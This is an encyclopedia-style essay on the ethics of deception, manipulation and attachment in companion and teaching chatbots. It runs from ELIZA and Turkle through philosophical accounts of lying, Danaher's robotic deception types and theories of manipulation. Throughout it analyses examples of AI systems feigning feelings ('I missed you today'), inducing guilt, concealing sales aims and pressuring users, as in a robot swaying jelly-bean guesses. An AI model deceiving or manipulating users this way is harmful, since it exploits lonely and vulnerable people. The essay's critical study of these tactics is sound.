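# Deception, Manipulation and Emotional Attachment in Teaching and Companion Chatbots

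## The agents in question and how the dispute began

A conversational agent is software, with or without a robot body, that talks with a person in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, is the example most readers will know, but such programs were in use well before then. In *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), France's pilot committee on digital ethics (CNPEN) found them in health care, banking, insurance, customer support and education.

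Most of the moral argument has been about two kinds of agent. A companion agent offers friendship, romance or emotional support over a long period. One example is Replika, an app released in 2017, in which the user creates a character and talks to it as a friend, mentor, sibling or lover. A pedagogical agent teaches or coaches a student, or learns alongside one. For example, Tega, a small robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tells stories with young children to build their vocabulary.

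These agents produce sentences, such as "I am sorry to hear that," that normally express the speaker's feelings. People have argued since the 1960s, when the programs were far cruder, about whether it matters when nobody has those feelings.

### Why people respond to a program as if to a person

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Speech triggers it very easily. CNPEN points out that people have always projected thought, will and desire onto whatever addressed them in words, whether a statue, a stone or a god. The committee describes this projection as spontaneous and often unconscious, and thinks it happens however much personality developers give a chatbot. It usually lasts as long as the conversation.

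The puzzle, then, is mainly why people who have the facts right still respond socially, rather than why some people get the facts wrong. There are two main explanations, which complement each other. The inventor of the first chatbot attributed the response to how conversation works. A colleague of the inventor, who spent years watching children and old people with robots, attributed it to evolution and caregiving.

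### ELIZA

The chatbot was ELIZA, invented by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes how it worked. The program scanned each sentence a user typed from left to right for keywords, then tried templates associated with the highest-ranked keyword it found. For example, one template split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A matching rule then dropped the first piece, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase at the front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program copied the word "hate" without analysing it and would have handled any other verb the same way. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

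*Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025), which revisits the program's recovered source code, objects that calling ELIZA a simple pattern-matcher understates how sophisticated the platform was. That may be right, but the procedure uses no knowledge of what hatred is.

ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats a patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist is one of the few people who can get away with seeming to know nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you will assume the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. Speakers routinely credit other people with background knowledge and insight to make sense of their replies, and they do the same with a machine. This conversational explanation of anthropomorphism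 doesn't require speakers to be mistaken about what the machine is.

The design relied on that generosity. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that DOCTOR was meant to keep the conversation going, even if it had to hide its misunderstandings. The experimenters also asked newcomers to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. When they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse.

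The same paper contains the most famous anecdote in the field. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how powerful the illusion was. It is weak evidence, because a person can want to be alone with a diary without supposing that the diary understands, and she was typing in front of her boss. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have searched the MIT archives for her name, accept that she used the program. They also found that the well-known sample dialogue, in which a young woman complains about her boyfriend and her father, changed from version to version before reaching its final form, and they suspect that Weizenbaum assembled it from several conversations.

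Some other users believed that ELIZA was human, and Weizenbaum had great trouble convincing them that it was not. The program therefore drew people in from the beginning, whether or not it fooled them.

Weizenbaum already understood that programs could fool people. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its legacy, cites a 1962 article in which he proposed measuring the success of the author of an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they failed to catch on. He also published the tricks he used. Later, he was alarmed by how little trickery it took. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a computer's words became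 known by a milder name, the ELIZA effect. Meanwhile, psychiatrists were urging him to develop ELIZA for clinical use.

Weizenbaum had more than one objection to that. He disliked the pretence of sympathy. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he thought the deception turned a meeting that might have changed both parties into an alienating one. John McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a computer would come to see themselves as objects. The reply did not mention deception, and patients who knew they were talking to a computer would face the same danger. This objection is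 a prediction about patients, and the reply offers no data for it.

### Turkle and the machines that ask for care

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology, taught courses with Weizenbaum at MIT and at first wanted to reassure him. As she recalls in *Diary* (2006), ELIZA's users seemed to her to vent to the program in a spirit of "as if", much as one writes in a diary, while the difference between program and person stayed clear. Thirty years later she wondered whether she had underestimated users' connection with the program. She was unsettled by what she named relational artefacts, a new class of machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs.

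The Tamagotchi, a toy craze of the 1997 holiday season, was the first to reach American shops. It was a creature on a tiny screen in a plastic egg that died if its owner didn't feed it, clean it, nurse it and keep it amused. Children had their parents look after it during school hours, so the toys beeped during business meetings. Turkle concluded from this in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) that people become attached to machines they look after. More broadly, she argues that humans evolved without ever having to tell real relationships from simulated ones, so a machine that makes eye contact or follows someone around the room pushes what she calls "Darwinian buttons", and people respond before they reflect.

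Her most telling observation was of thirty children aged 5 to 13 who met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, in 2001. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and sang and danced to cheer it up. Cog's principal developer then spent about half an hour showing them how the robot tracked eyes, followed motion and imitated gestures, as well as the long list of instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes of the demonstration, the children were again competing for Cog's attention as a playmate.

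That result bears directly on whether telling users the truth changes how they behave, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Turkle reports what children did without a comparison group, and children also play devotedly with dolls they know to be dolls. Turkle's answer is that a child invents the wishes of a passive teddy bear, whereas a relational artefact cries or calls out "Hug me!", so the child responds to a demand the child did not invent. When thirty schoolchildren took home Furbies, owl-like toys that start out babbling and shift to English over time, most believed that they had taught the toy to speak. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement because they wanted their own Furby cured.

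Adults responded too. In a nursing home near Boston, Turkle watched a woman holding Paro, a robot seal that is sold as therapeutic and reacts to voices and to how people stroke it. The woman's son had broken off contact with her. She decided that Paro was sad as well, and comforted it. Turkle does not deny that the woman got something from this, but asks whether an exchange can be good for someone if it depends on the machine persuading them that it knows and cares about them, or whether it only feels good. Most later arguments about pretended feeling are attempts to answer this question.

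### Oxford, October 2007

By then engineers were setting out to build such companions. COMPANIONS, a project with European Commission funding, was developing software that would talk with its owner over years and build a record of that person's life. Its Senior Companion was to keep lonely old people company, help them find information and services, and support them in emergencies. Another prototype was to coach its owner on diet and exercise. On 26 October 2007 the project's leader, Yorick Wilks, brought computer scientists and social scientists together at Oxford to discuss what building such companions might lead to. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) records their hopes and fears.

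Some of the hopes were practical. Will Lowe, one of the participants, pictured a companion that holds people to their own long-term plans, such as finishing a course of antibiotics, when they are tempted to abandon them. Wilks described an elderly Japanese woman who kissed her talking doll, felt safe when it chattered in the next room and found that it eased her loneliness more than praying at her dead husband's shrine. The doll could also alert the health authorities if her routine changed. David Levy, who has written on love between people and robots, went much further and welcomed the prospect of people falling in love with software. He was sure that machines would simulate the full range of human emotions within twenty years. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, thought it would be "tragic" to mistake such a thing for human love.

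The psychologist Roddy Cowie set out the main ethical worries about emotion. A device may signal feelings that it does not have. It may misread its owner's mood and, for example, fail to call for help. Or it may be so agreeable that its owner loses the motivation to deal with less agreeable human beings and ends up more isolated than before. Cowie called this last worry the "lotus eater" problem, after the sailors in Homer who eat a sweet fruit and forget about going home. On deception, Wilks replied that companions were not meant to fool anyone about what they are. Turkle was less comfortable. She called the simplest of these toys "cheap dates" because they need to do so little to win people's trust. Peltu and Wilks noted that fraudsters could exploit this.

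The participants disagreed even about what a companion was. Masthoff, reviewing the 2010 book that grew out of the forum, found that the chapters often contradicted one another on whether a companion needs a body, emotions or conversation. Levy thought falling in love with one perfectly normal, while the computer scientist Joanna Bryson regarded companions as servants that people own and may switch off. Masthoff also noticed that the contributors had little evidence. They had striking stories, including one of an owner who refused to board a plane because the Tamagotchi would die, but few companions existed in 2007 and hardly any studies had looked at people using them.

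### Three questions

The Oxford worries have since been separated into three questions. The first is whether an agent may deceive the people it talks to by causing or sustaining a false belief in them. The second is whether it may manipulate them by using trickery, pressure or a weakness instead of reasons they could assess. The third is whether its designers must prevent attachment from becoming excessive. A product can raise one of these questions without the others, but people tend to argue about them as if they were one because the same product often raises all three.

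Users who took ELIZA for a human being were plainly deceived. But someone can believe this throughout a ten-minute session without being manipulated or becoming attached to the program.

Manipulation does not require a false belief. Peltu and Wilks imagined a supermarket that gives away simple companions to chat about shopping with lonely and bored customers. Suppose the companion says from the start that it is a program and that the shop pays for it, and every price it quotes is correct. If it makes its offers only on the evenings when the customer is loneliest, the shop is exploiting that loneliness even though the customer believes nothing false.

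People can become attached to a machine without being deceived or manipulated. Cynthia Breazeal led the team at MIT that designed Kismet, a robotic head that responds to faces and tones of voice roughly as a two-year-old would. When she finished her doctorate, the laboratory that had paid for Kismet kept it. Turkle reports that Breazeal felt a sharp sense of loss, and that building another Kismet would not have been the same. Breazeal felt this even though she knew what was inside Kismet as well as almost anyone. Turkle mentions no harm to her, but if a user's attachment of this kind became harmful, telling the user that Kismet was a machine would do little to help.

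## What counts as deception or manipulation by a machine

Suppose a companion app greets a user with "I missed you today". The user knows it is a program, and the program did nothing between the user's last message and the greeting, so it could not have registered the absence. Some people would call the greeting a lie, or at least a deception, some would call it manipulative, and others would call it polite. Who is right depends partly on facts about the user and the company, and partly on definitions that philosophers wrote with human speakers in mind.

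### Lying

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one, which has four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, and the other person does not have to believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, so he is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

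The greeting is clearly addressed to a person, but the other conditions for lying are harder to meet. On one common analysis, even making a statement involves intending the hearer to take one's words in a certain way. A liar must also believe that the statement is false, so if the app has no beliefs about whether it missed anyone, it can't lie, even if the greeting is false. The greeting seems closer to what philosophers call bullshitting, which is speaking without regard for the truth.

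Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. They do so to account for bald-faced lies, such as a guilty witness saying "I did not do it" when the evidence is overwhelming and nobody will believe him. Thomas Carson instead ties lying to guaranteeing that what one says is true. This matters for chatbots because users know they are talking to a machine. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she would rather not see him, the sentence is false, but the servant hasn't guaranteed its truth and so hasn't lied. A chatbot's "I missed you today" might be a polite formula of the same kind. But the user has to understand it that way, and a company that advertises its app as a friend who cares gives users some reason to take it literally.

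Ordinary speakers may not share the philosophers' reservations about machines. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk and kept the 333 who passed the checks. They read about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he answers that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". Kneer also varied whether the manager really was in her office or had just gone out without Ken's knowledge.

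When the claim was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When the claim was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every version, roughly three quarters or more of participants thought that Ken had intended to deceive the guest, although when the claim was true they were more likely to think this of the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human. When the claim was true, fewer than 20% thought that Ken had actually deceived the guest, so the participants, like the philosophers, distinguished lying from successfully deceiving someone.

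These results suggest that the everyday concept of lying does not exclude machines. They are weaker evidence that people would attribute beliefs to a real chatbot, because the story had already told participants what the robot knew and thought. The results also come from a single story, in which Ken misinforms the guest about the manager's whereabouts rather than about Ken's own feelings. People's willingness to attribute mental states to machines seems to depend on context. In other research that Kneer cites, people were unwilling to say that an AI had wanted to make a painting, even when they accepted the painting as art. They might be just as unwilling to say that an app intended anything by "I missed you today".

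### Deceiving with and without intent

Deception, unlike lying, occurs only if someone comes to hold a false belief. One can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag to make a thief think one is going on holiday. One can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

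Under the traditional definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Carson loosens the last condition, so that the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. This change removes one obstacle to saying that machines deceive, since a program without beliefs doesn't believe what it prints, but the program still lacks the required intention.

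Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say that she has deceived him inadvertently. Others, including Carson, would say that she has misled him but not deceived him. Both sides agree on what happened, so they mostly disagree about what "deceive" means.

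Whether a manufacturer's product counts as deceptive can depend on whether deception requires intention. Sorell and Draper hold that it does, and concluded that Paro, a robot seal, involves no deception because it can comfort people without anyone trying to make them believe that it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a person is deceived if Paro's appearance and movements lead them to believe that it is sentient, whatever the manufacturer intended.

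To show that deception doesn't require intent, the Sharkeys give examples from animals and care homes. The edible viceroy butterfly doesn't intend to mislead birds, but it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls that were made as toys for children. Many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and even give up their own bed for it.

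These examples are less alike than the Sharkeys suggest. Evolution preserved the viceroy's markings because they mislead birds, but the doll's features don't exist because they mislead people with dementia. One could therefore count a signal as deceptive only if it is there because it misleads, in which case the butterfly deceives and the doll doesn't. This seems a useful test for companion apps. If a company tried several greetings and kept "I missed you today" because users who took it seriously came back more often, the greeting is like the butterfly's markings, even if nobody at the company thought about what users would believe. If the greeting is there only because it sounds friendly, it is more like the doll.

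Judith Simon, a professor of the ethics of information technology at Hamburg, also drops the requirement of intent in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, for three reasons. Deception can do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Outsiders often can't tell whether it was intended. And a definition that requires intent makes it harder to hold developers responsible. Simon compares deception to discrimination, where one doctrine requires an intention to treat a group worse and another requires only that a practice affects groups differently.

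Simon concedes that a wide definition of deception blurs the difference between being deceived and making a mistake. This is a serious drawback. Someone who names a robot vacuum cleaner and decides that it is fond of them has made a mistake, and it would be odd to say that the manufacturer deceived them. Simon thinks the ethical reasons for a wide definition are strong enough to outweigh this. But they are mainly reasons for holding companies responsible for false beliefs they could have prevented, and calling the companies negligent would do that. The Sharkeys come close to this position when they say that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. They borrow an example from Matthias, in which a machine says "I love you" and the deception is "foreseen but not intended".

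On any of these definitions, the greeting deceives the user only if the user ends up believing something false. A user who knows that the app is a program can still believe that it felt their absence. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute reports a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be ChatGPT. People who think this could take the greeting literally. Other users will hear a pleasantry, or play along like the audience at a magic show, as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh describes such illusions. The company hasn't deceived these users, even if it meant to.

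### Whose intention?

If deception requires intention, the intention behind a companion app's deception could belong to the program, the developer who trained it, or the operator who runs it as a product.

Kneer thinks a program might be able to intend to deceive, because it can represent a claim as false and can have a goal state, which are roughly the ingredients of such an intention. John Danaher, whose *Robot Betrayal* (2020) is a guide to the ethics of robotic deception, likewise thinks a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive in pursuit of another goal. The Sharkeys reply that a robot can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They mention robots that Arkin and colleagues described as having deceived an observer about their route, although a programmer had coded the deceptive behaviour by hand.

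That reply works less well for their other example, an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved to send deceptive signals to other robots. The experimenters designed the situation and the objective, but they didn't write the signals. Their design may be enough to make them responsible for the deception, but it doesn't follow that anyone intended it.

Companion apps that run on language models raise the same difficulty. The model learned from human writing, in which people often say they missed each other after time apart, so perhaps no employee wrote or approved "I missed you today". The developer may have intended only to make a fluent model. An operator who instructed the model to play an affectionate partner did intend sentences like this one, but may not have intended users to believe them, and a company can easily deny that intention.

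Danaher avoids some of this difficulty by looking at purposes. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal (speech, behaviour or appearance) in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The definition builds on work by Isaac and Bridewell, who also count flattery and distracting truths as deception if they break the norms of the conversation for an ulterior end. Danaher then says we should ask whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of the handsome Christian and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't really exist.

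The greeting presumably serves the operator's ends, since users who feel missed may keep paying. This approach doesn't require anyone to have intended to mislead. Its weakness is that nearly everything in a commercial product serves the seller's ends, so the condition about ulterior ends excludes very little. Whether something counts as deception therefore depends mostly on the condition about violated expectations.

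Whom people blame also matters in practice. Kneer worries that if people blame the robot for lying, they will put too little blame on the humans who use it, and he reports that his experiments with Michael Stuart found this.

### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher classifies robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- External state deception misleads the user about the world outside the robot. For example, a diagnostic robot might give a false impression of someone's health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
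- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a feeling or capacity that it actually lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a feeling, capacity or goal that the robot does have. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from the user while it goes on recording with a concealed camera.

Danaher finds external state deception philosophically unexciting, because the same rules should apply to robots as to people. He complains that critics lump superficial and hidden state deception together as "dishonest anthropomorphism", although either can occur without the other. A robot with working eyes and a concealed camera involves only hidden state deception, while one with sightless eyes and no camera involves only superficial state deception.

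Danaher argues that signals like "I missed you today" usually aren't deceptive, even though they look like textbook cases of superficial state deception. A woman can't look inside her partner's mind, so she has to judge whether he loves her by what he does. If he consistently behaves lovingly, she is entitled to believe that he loves her. She may also be relying on his having a human body and a brain, but Danaher replies that neither should override the evidence of behaviour. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave much like everyone else, and nobody thinks their feelings are less genuine. Even if one of them turned out to have no brain tissue at all, it is hard to see why people should start to disregard what that person said and did. So if a robot behaves in all respects as if it loves its user, the user is entitled to believe that it does. Danaher calls this view ethical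 behaviourism. It concerns what counts as evidence of love, and leaves open what love ultimately is.

Ethical behaviourism doesn't entitle a robot's makers to have it claim any feeling they like. Painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see, and one finds out by testing whether it can describe what is in front of it. The greeting "I missed you today" may do badly on a similar test. People who miss someone usually mind a week's absence more than an hour's. If the app prints the greeting as readily after ten minutes as after ten days, its behaviour doesn't match the claim, and by Danaher's standard the user should stop believing it.

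The best objection is that a language model's behaviour is weak evidence of feeling. When people cry, the most likely explanation is usually that they are sad. When a language model prints "I missed you today", another explanation is that it learned to write what people write in such situations. It would probably have printed the sentence whether or not it had any feelings, so the sentence is very weak evidence that it has them. ELIZA is the extreme case, because nobody who has seen the template behind "What makes you think I hate you" would read concern into it. Danaher's replies about bodies and brains don't answer this objection, which would apply equally to a program running on living tissue. People also learn the phrase from one another, but everyone knows from their own case that the feeling can come with the words, and other people resemble them much more closely than a language model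 does.

Danaher also appeals to caution. He thinks that when it isn't clear to whom people owe duties, they should risk including too many beings rather than too few. That is a decent reason not to be cruel to a whimpering robot, but a poor reason to assure a lonely user that an app has missed them, because the user is the one harmed if the assurance is false.

Damiano and Dumouchel defend pretended emotion differently, in an argument Danaher discusses. They hold that emotional signals help two parties coordinate, and that people react to them automatically, without forming beliefs that could be false. This may well be true of the warmth a user feels on reading the greeting, but a user who cancels a weekend away because the app would be upset is acting on a belief that could be false.

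Danaher is strict about hidden states. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a market exchange, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. People in a thick relation share a history and a sense of belonging, and owe each other loyalty. Betrayal "unglues" such a relation by giving one party good reason to reconsider what it meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does. Danaher thinks that companion robots can enter thick relations, because their makers market them as friends and because they share experiences with their users. He would therefore call it a betrayal if the app printed "I missed you today" whenever its software estimated that a user was about to cancel, because the greeting would conceal a sales function and the company would be the third party.

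He adds that critics who dismiss every friendship with a robot as fake can't easily explain what is especially bad about this, since there would be no real relation to betray. That seems wrong, because a swindler who courts a widow for her money betrays her even though they never had a real relationship. He invited her trust and then used it against her. Danaher notes that lawyers owe loyalty to their clients without being their friends, although he thinks such professional duties currently cover too few cases. One can therefore accept his strictness about hidden states and still reject ethical behaviourism.

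### Simon's four deceptions and the levels of 2026

Danaher was writing about robots with bodies, before ChatGPT. Simon lists four kinds of deception involving generative AI, meaning programs that produce new text, images or sound. People may be deceived about whether they are dealing with a human, as when a customer takes a chatbot for an employee. They may be deceived about what the AI can do, such as empathize or understand. Content that someone made with AI, such as a faked video of a politician, may deceive them. They may also be deceived about how a tool works, especially when companies build generative AI into other software. For example, companies have promoted chatbots as the future of search, although a search engine finds existing texts and a language model generates new ones.

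A chatbot's "I missed you today" belongs with the deceptions about capacities, on which Simon and Danaher disagree. Simon holds that current systems only simulate empathy, which is different from having it. Deception about how a tool works has no obvious counterpart on Danaher's list, but it matters for teaching. A student who asks a chatbot for sources and receives an invented one forms a false belief about the literature because they already had a false belief about the tool. Simon's broad definition makes little difference to faked videos, whose makers usually know they are deceiving people. It matters much more for capacities and tools, where companies can say that users simply misunderstood.

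Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank systems by how much humanity they claim. Their examples give a good idea of the levels:

| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where Babel and colleagues might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
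| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2 | Aims of its own, without such reminders | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Exercise coaching, children's learning tools |
| 3 | A self, with feelings or desires | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

They place Replika at Level 3 because it claims to "love" and "miss" its users, so "I missed you today" would also be at Level 3. Adding one sentence, such as a reminder that the app is a machine and can't miss anyone, could bring the message back to Level 1.

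The framework classifies what a system claims and ignores what users believe, which makes it easy to apply but a poor definition of deception. The greeting stays at Level 3 even if the user was never fooled, and a silent vacuum cleaner stays at Level 0 even if its owner thinks it has feelings. The Sharkeys' approach would lead to the opposite conclusion in both cases. The paper also has some internal tensions. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act but count unintentional design as well, and they say they are agnostic about whether AI is sentient but call a machine's claim to selfhood an explicit lie. They present the framework as a preliminary draft meant to make designers think about which humanlike features a product needs, and it seems well suited to that purpose.

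### False beliefs that may not be deceptions

The dispute over intent may matter less than it seems. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) searched for ethical work on chatbots built on language models and narrowed 910 records down to 22 studies. These studies most commonly treat anthropomorphism as something users do. Cues are the features that invite it, such as a name, an avatar or the words "I feel". The greeting is a cue, but whether it leads someone to attribute human qualities to the chatbot depends on the user.

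The reviewers found that this literature doesn't equate anthropomorphism with deception. Marchegiani, whose work the review includes, argues that if deception requires an intention to mislead, it isn't clear that humanlike chatbots always deceive people. Marchegiani is concerned instead that users form false beliefs that undermine their autonomy. As Babel and colleagues summarise the argument, such beliefs lead people to apply social norms where they don't belong, sometimes even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. A user might apologise to the app for being away, or feel obliged to make up for it.

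This is probably the most useful way to look at the greeting. Sorell and Draper can agree with the Sharkeys that a user who feels such an obligation is mistaken, that the mistake could be harmful, and that the company could have prevented it. They would still disagree about whether to call the company a deceiver, which affects how much to blame it. We can't tell from the review how often users make such mistakes, because only six of the 22 studies were empirical and the reviewers did not assess the quality of any of them.

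### Manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists tactics such as guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail (threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship). Most accounts of what these tactics have in common fall into three groups.

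One group holds that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. But few tactics bypass reason completely. A guilt trip, for example, gives its target something to think about. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers the supermarket companion that saves its offers for the customer's loneliest evenings, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden.

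Another group regards manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, manipulators try to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves consider inappropriate. They might deceive people, or make them feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The trickery account therefore covers open guilt trips, which is an advantage over defining manipulation as hidden influence. It is the most influential account. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits it with explaining many standard cases but argues that it "fails where it matters most". Applied to machines, it has the same problem as the traditional definition of deception. It depends on what the manipulator thinks is appropriate, so there has to be someone behind the app who has a view on that.

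The remaining group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion: the manipulator makes refusing unpleasant but still possible. This definition fits nagging and emotional blackmail, but it fits less well with subtler methods, such as when a surgeon tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

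If the surgeon is manipulating the patients, he is doing it without any falsehood, as the supermarket does with its offers. Defenders of the surgeon point out that he has to phrase the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but Jones still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an app has to greet its users somehow, but that doesn't entitle its operator to choose the greeting that works best on lonely people.

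A companion app could also manipulate its user with a true statement. Suppose it correctly displays "You haven't written for two days", and the operator chose that sentence to make people feel guilty. On the trickery account, this is manipulation, because nobody was waiting and the operator knows there is nothing to feel guilty about. On the hidden influence account, it depends on whether users could easily find out why the app displays such messages. On the pressure account, one such message is probably too mild to count, but one every hour might be enough.

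Whether "I missed you today" counts as manipulation depends partly on how the user takes it. If the user hears a pleasantry and gets on with the evening, there is little reason to call it manipulation under any of the three accounts. If the user believes it and stays up late to make amends, the trickery account applies, provided that the operator was counting on a reaction like that. The hardest case is a user who doesn't believe it but still feels bad about closing the app. Nobody has deceived this user, but the greeting may add to the pressure to stay, especially if the app repeats it when the user says goodbye, as some companion apps do.

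Such pressure can work. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar while a small humanoid robot tried to influence their answers. Although the participants could see that it was a robot, it influenced them significantly more when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited the count from its computer vision system.

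## Arguments that pretended feeling wrongs the user

Friends who plan a surprise party deceive the guest of honour, but few guests feel wronged. So even if a companion app deceives its user by saying "I missed you today", anyone who objects still has to explain why that deception is wrong. One of the earliest attempts to explain this was about a robot dog.

### Sparrow's robot dog

By 2002, Sony had sold about 90,000 of its AIBO robot dogs. AIBO could walk, chase a ball and answer to its name, and it displayed six "emotions" with its tail, eyes and body. It was obviously made of plastic, but Sony's publicity called it a companion "with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that robots like it would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called that hope misguided and unethical. His argument runs roughly as follows:

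1. Owners get the most important benefits of a pet, such as feeling loved, only if they believe, consciously or not, that it loves them back.
2. A robot dog feels nothing, so its owner's belief is a delusion.
3. Affection that rests on such a delusion adds nothing to a person's life.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
5. Therefore a robot dog gives its owner few real benefits, and people who intend or foresee the delusion do the owner a wrong.

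Sparrow calls the duty weak and mostly blames designers rather than owners. He doesn't object to giving an elderly relative a robot dog as an amusement, like a television or a spinning top. The giver does wrong only if they hope or foresee that the relative will treat it as a real pet.

To support the third premise, he imagines a family that connects its bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to balls and skiing downhill. Few people would find this acceptable, he says, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected. But grandparents who know the truth aren't deluded, so if the arrangement is still wrong, it must be for another reason, perhaps that the family has stopped visiting. The premise is also plausible only for goods like love and companionship. If stroking a warm robot lowers someone's blood pressure, that is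 a real benefit whatever they believe about the robot.

The first premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that owners know they have bought a robot, but infers that those who sincerely love it must be subconsciously mistaken. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on work about fiction to deny that such attachments involve sentimentality. People seem to feel real emotions about characters they know don't exist. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, argues that people can accept that a robot is a tool and still respond to it emotionally.

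This seems right, but it doesn't cover every case. Readers who cry over Anna Karenina don't believe that she lived, and they don't try to save her from the train. An owner who hurries home so that the robot dog won't be lonely is doing something like trying to save her, and Sparrow's argument still applies to that owner.

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, holds that people can show a vice by treating a robot cruelly but can't show a virtue by treating it kindly, because it isn't the sort of thing one can be kind to. He makes an exception for people who mistake the robot for something that feels. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint about sentimentality, because it means that only a deceived owner can show a robot real kindness.

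### Saying "I"

The comparison with fiction assumes that users can treat the agent's feelings as fiction. Judith Donath, who has written on the ethics of relationships with artificial beings, casts doubt on this by pointing out that a program that speaks in the first person already implies that it has a mind. In ordinary speech, "I" refers to a speaker with a point of view. A chatbot that writes "I think you should take the earlier train" therefore suggests that someone has a view about trains, although it has claimed no feelings. If the implication is false, the chatbot misleads people before it says anything affectionate. A disclaimer such as "I am only a program" can't entirely correct this, because it also uses "I".

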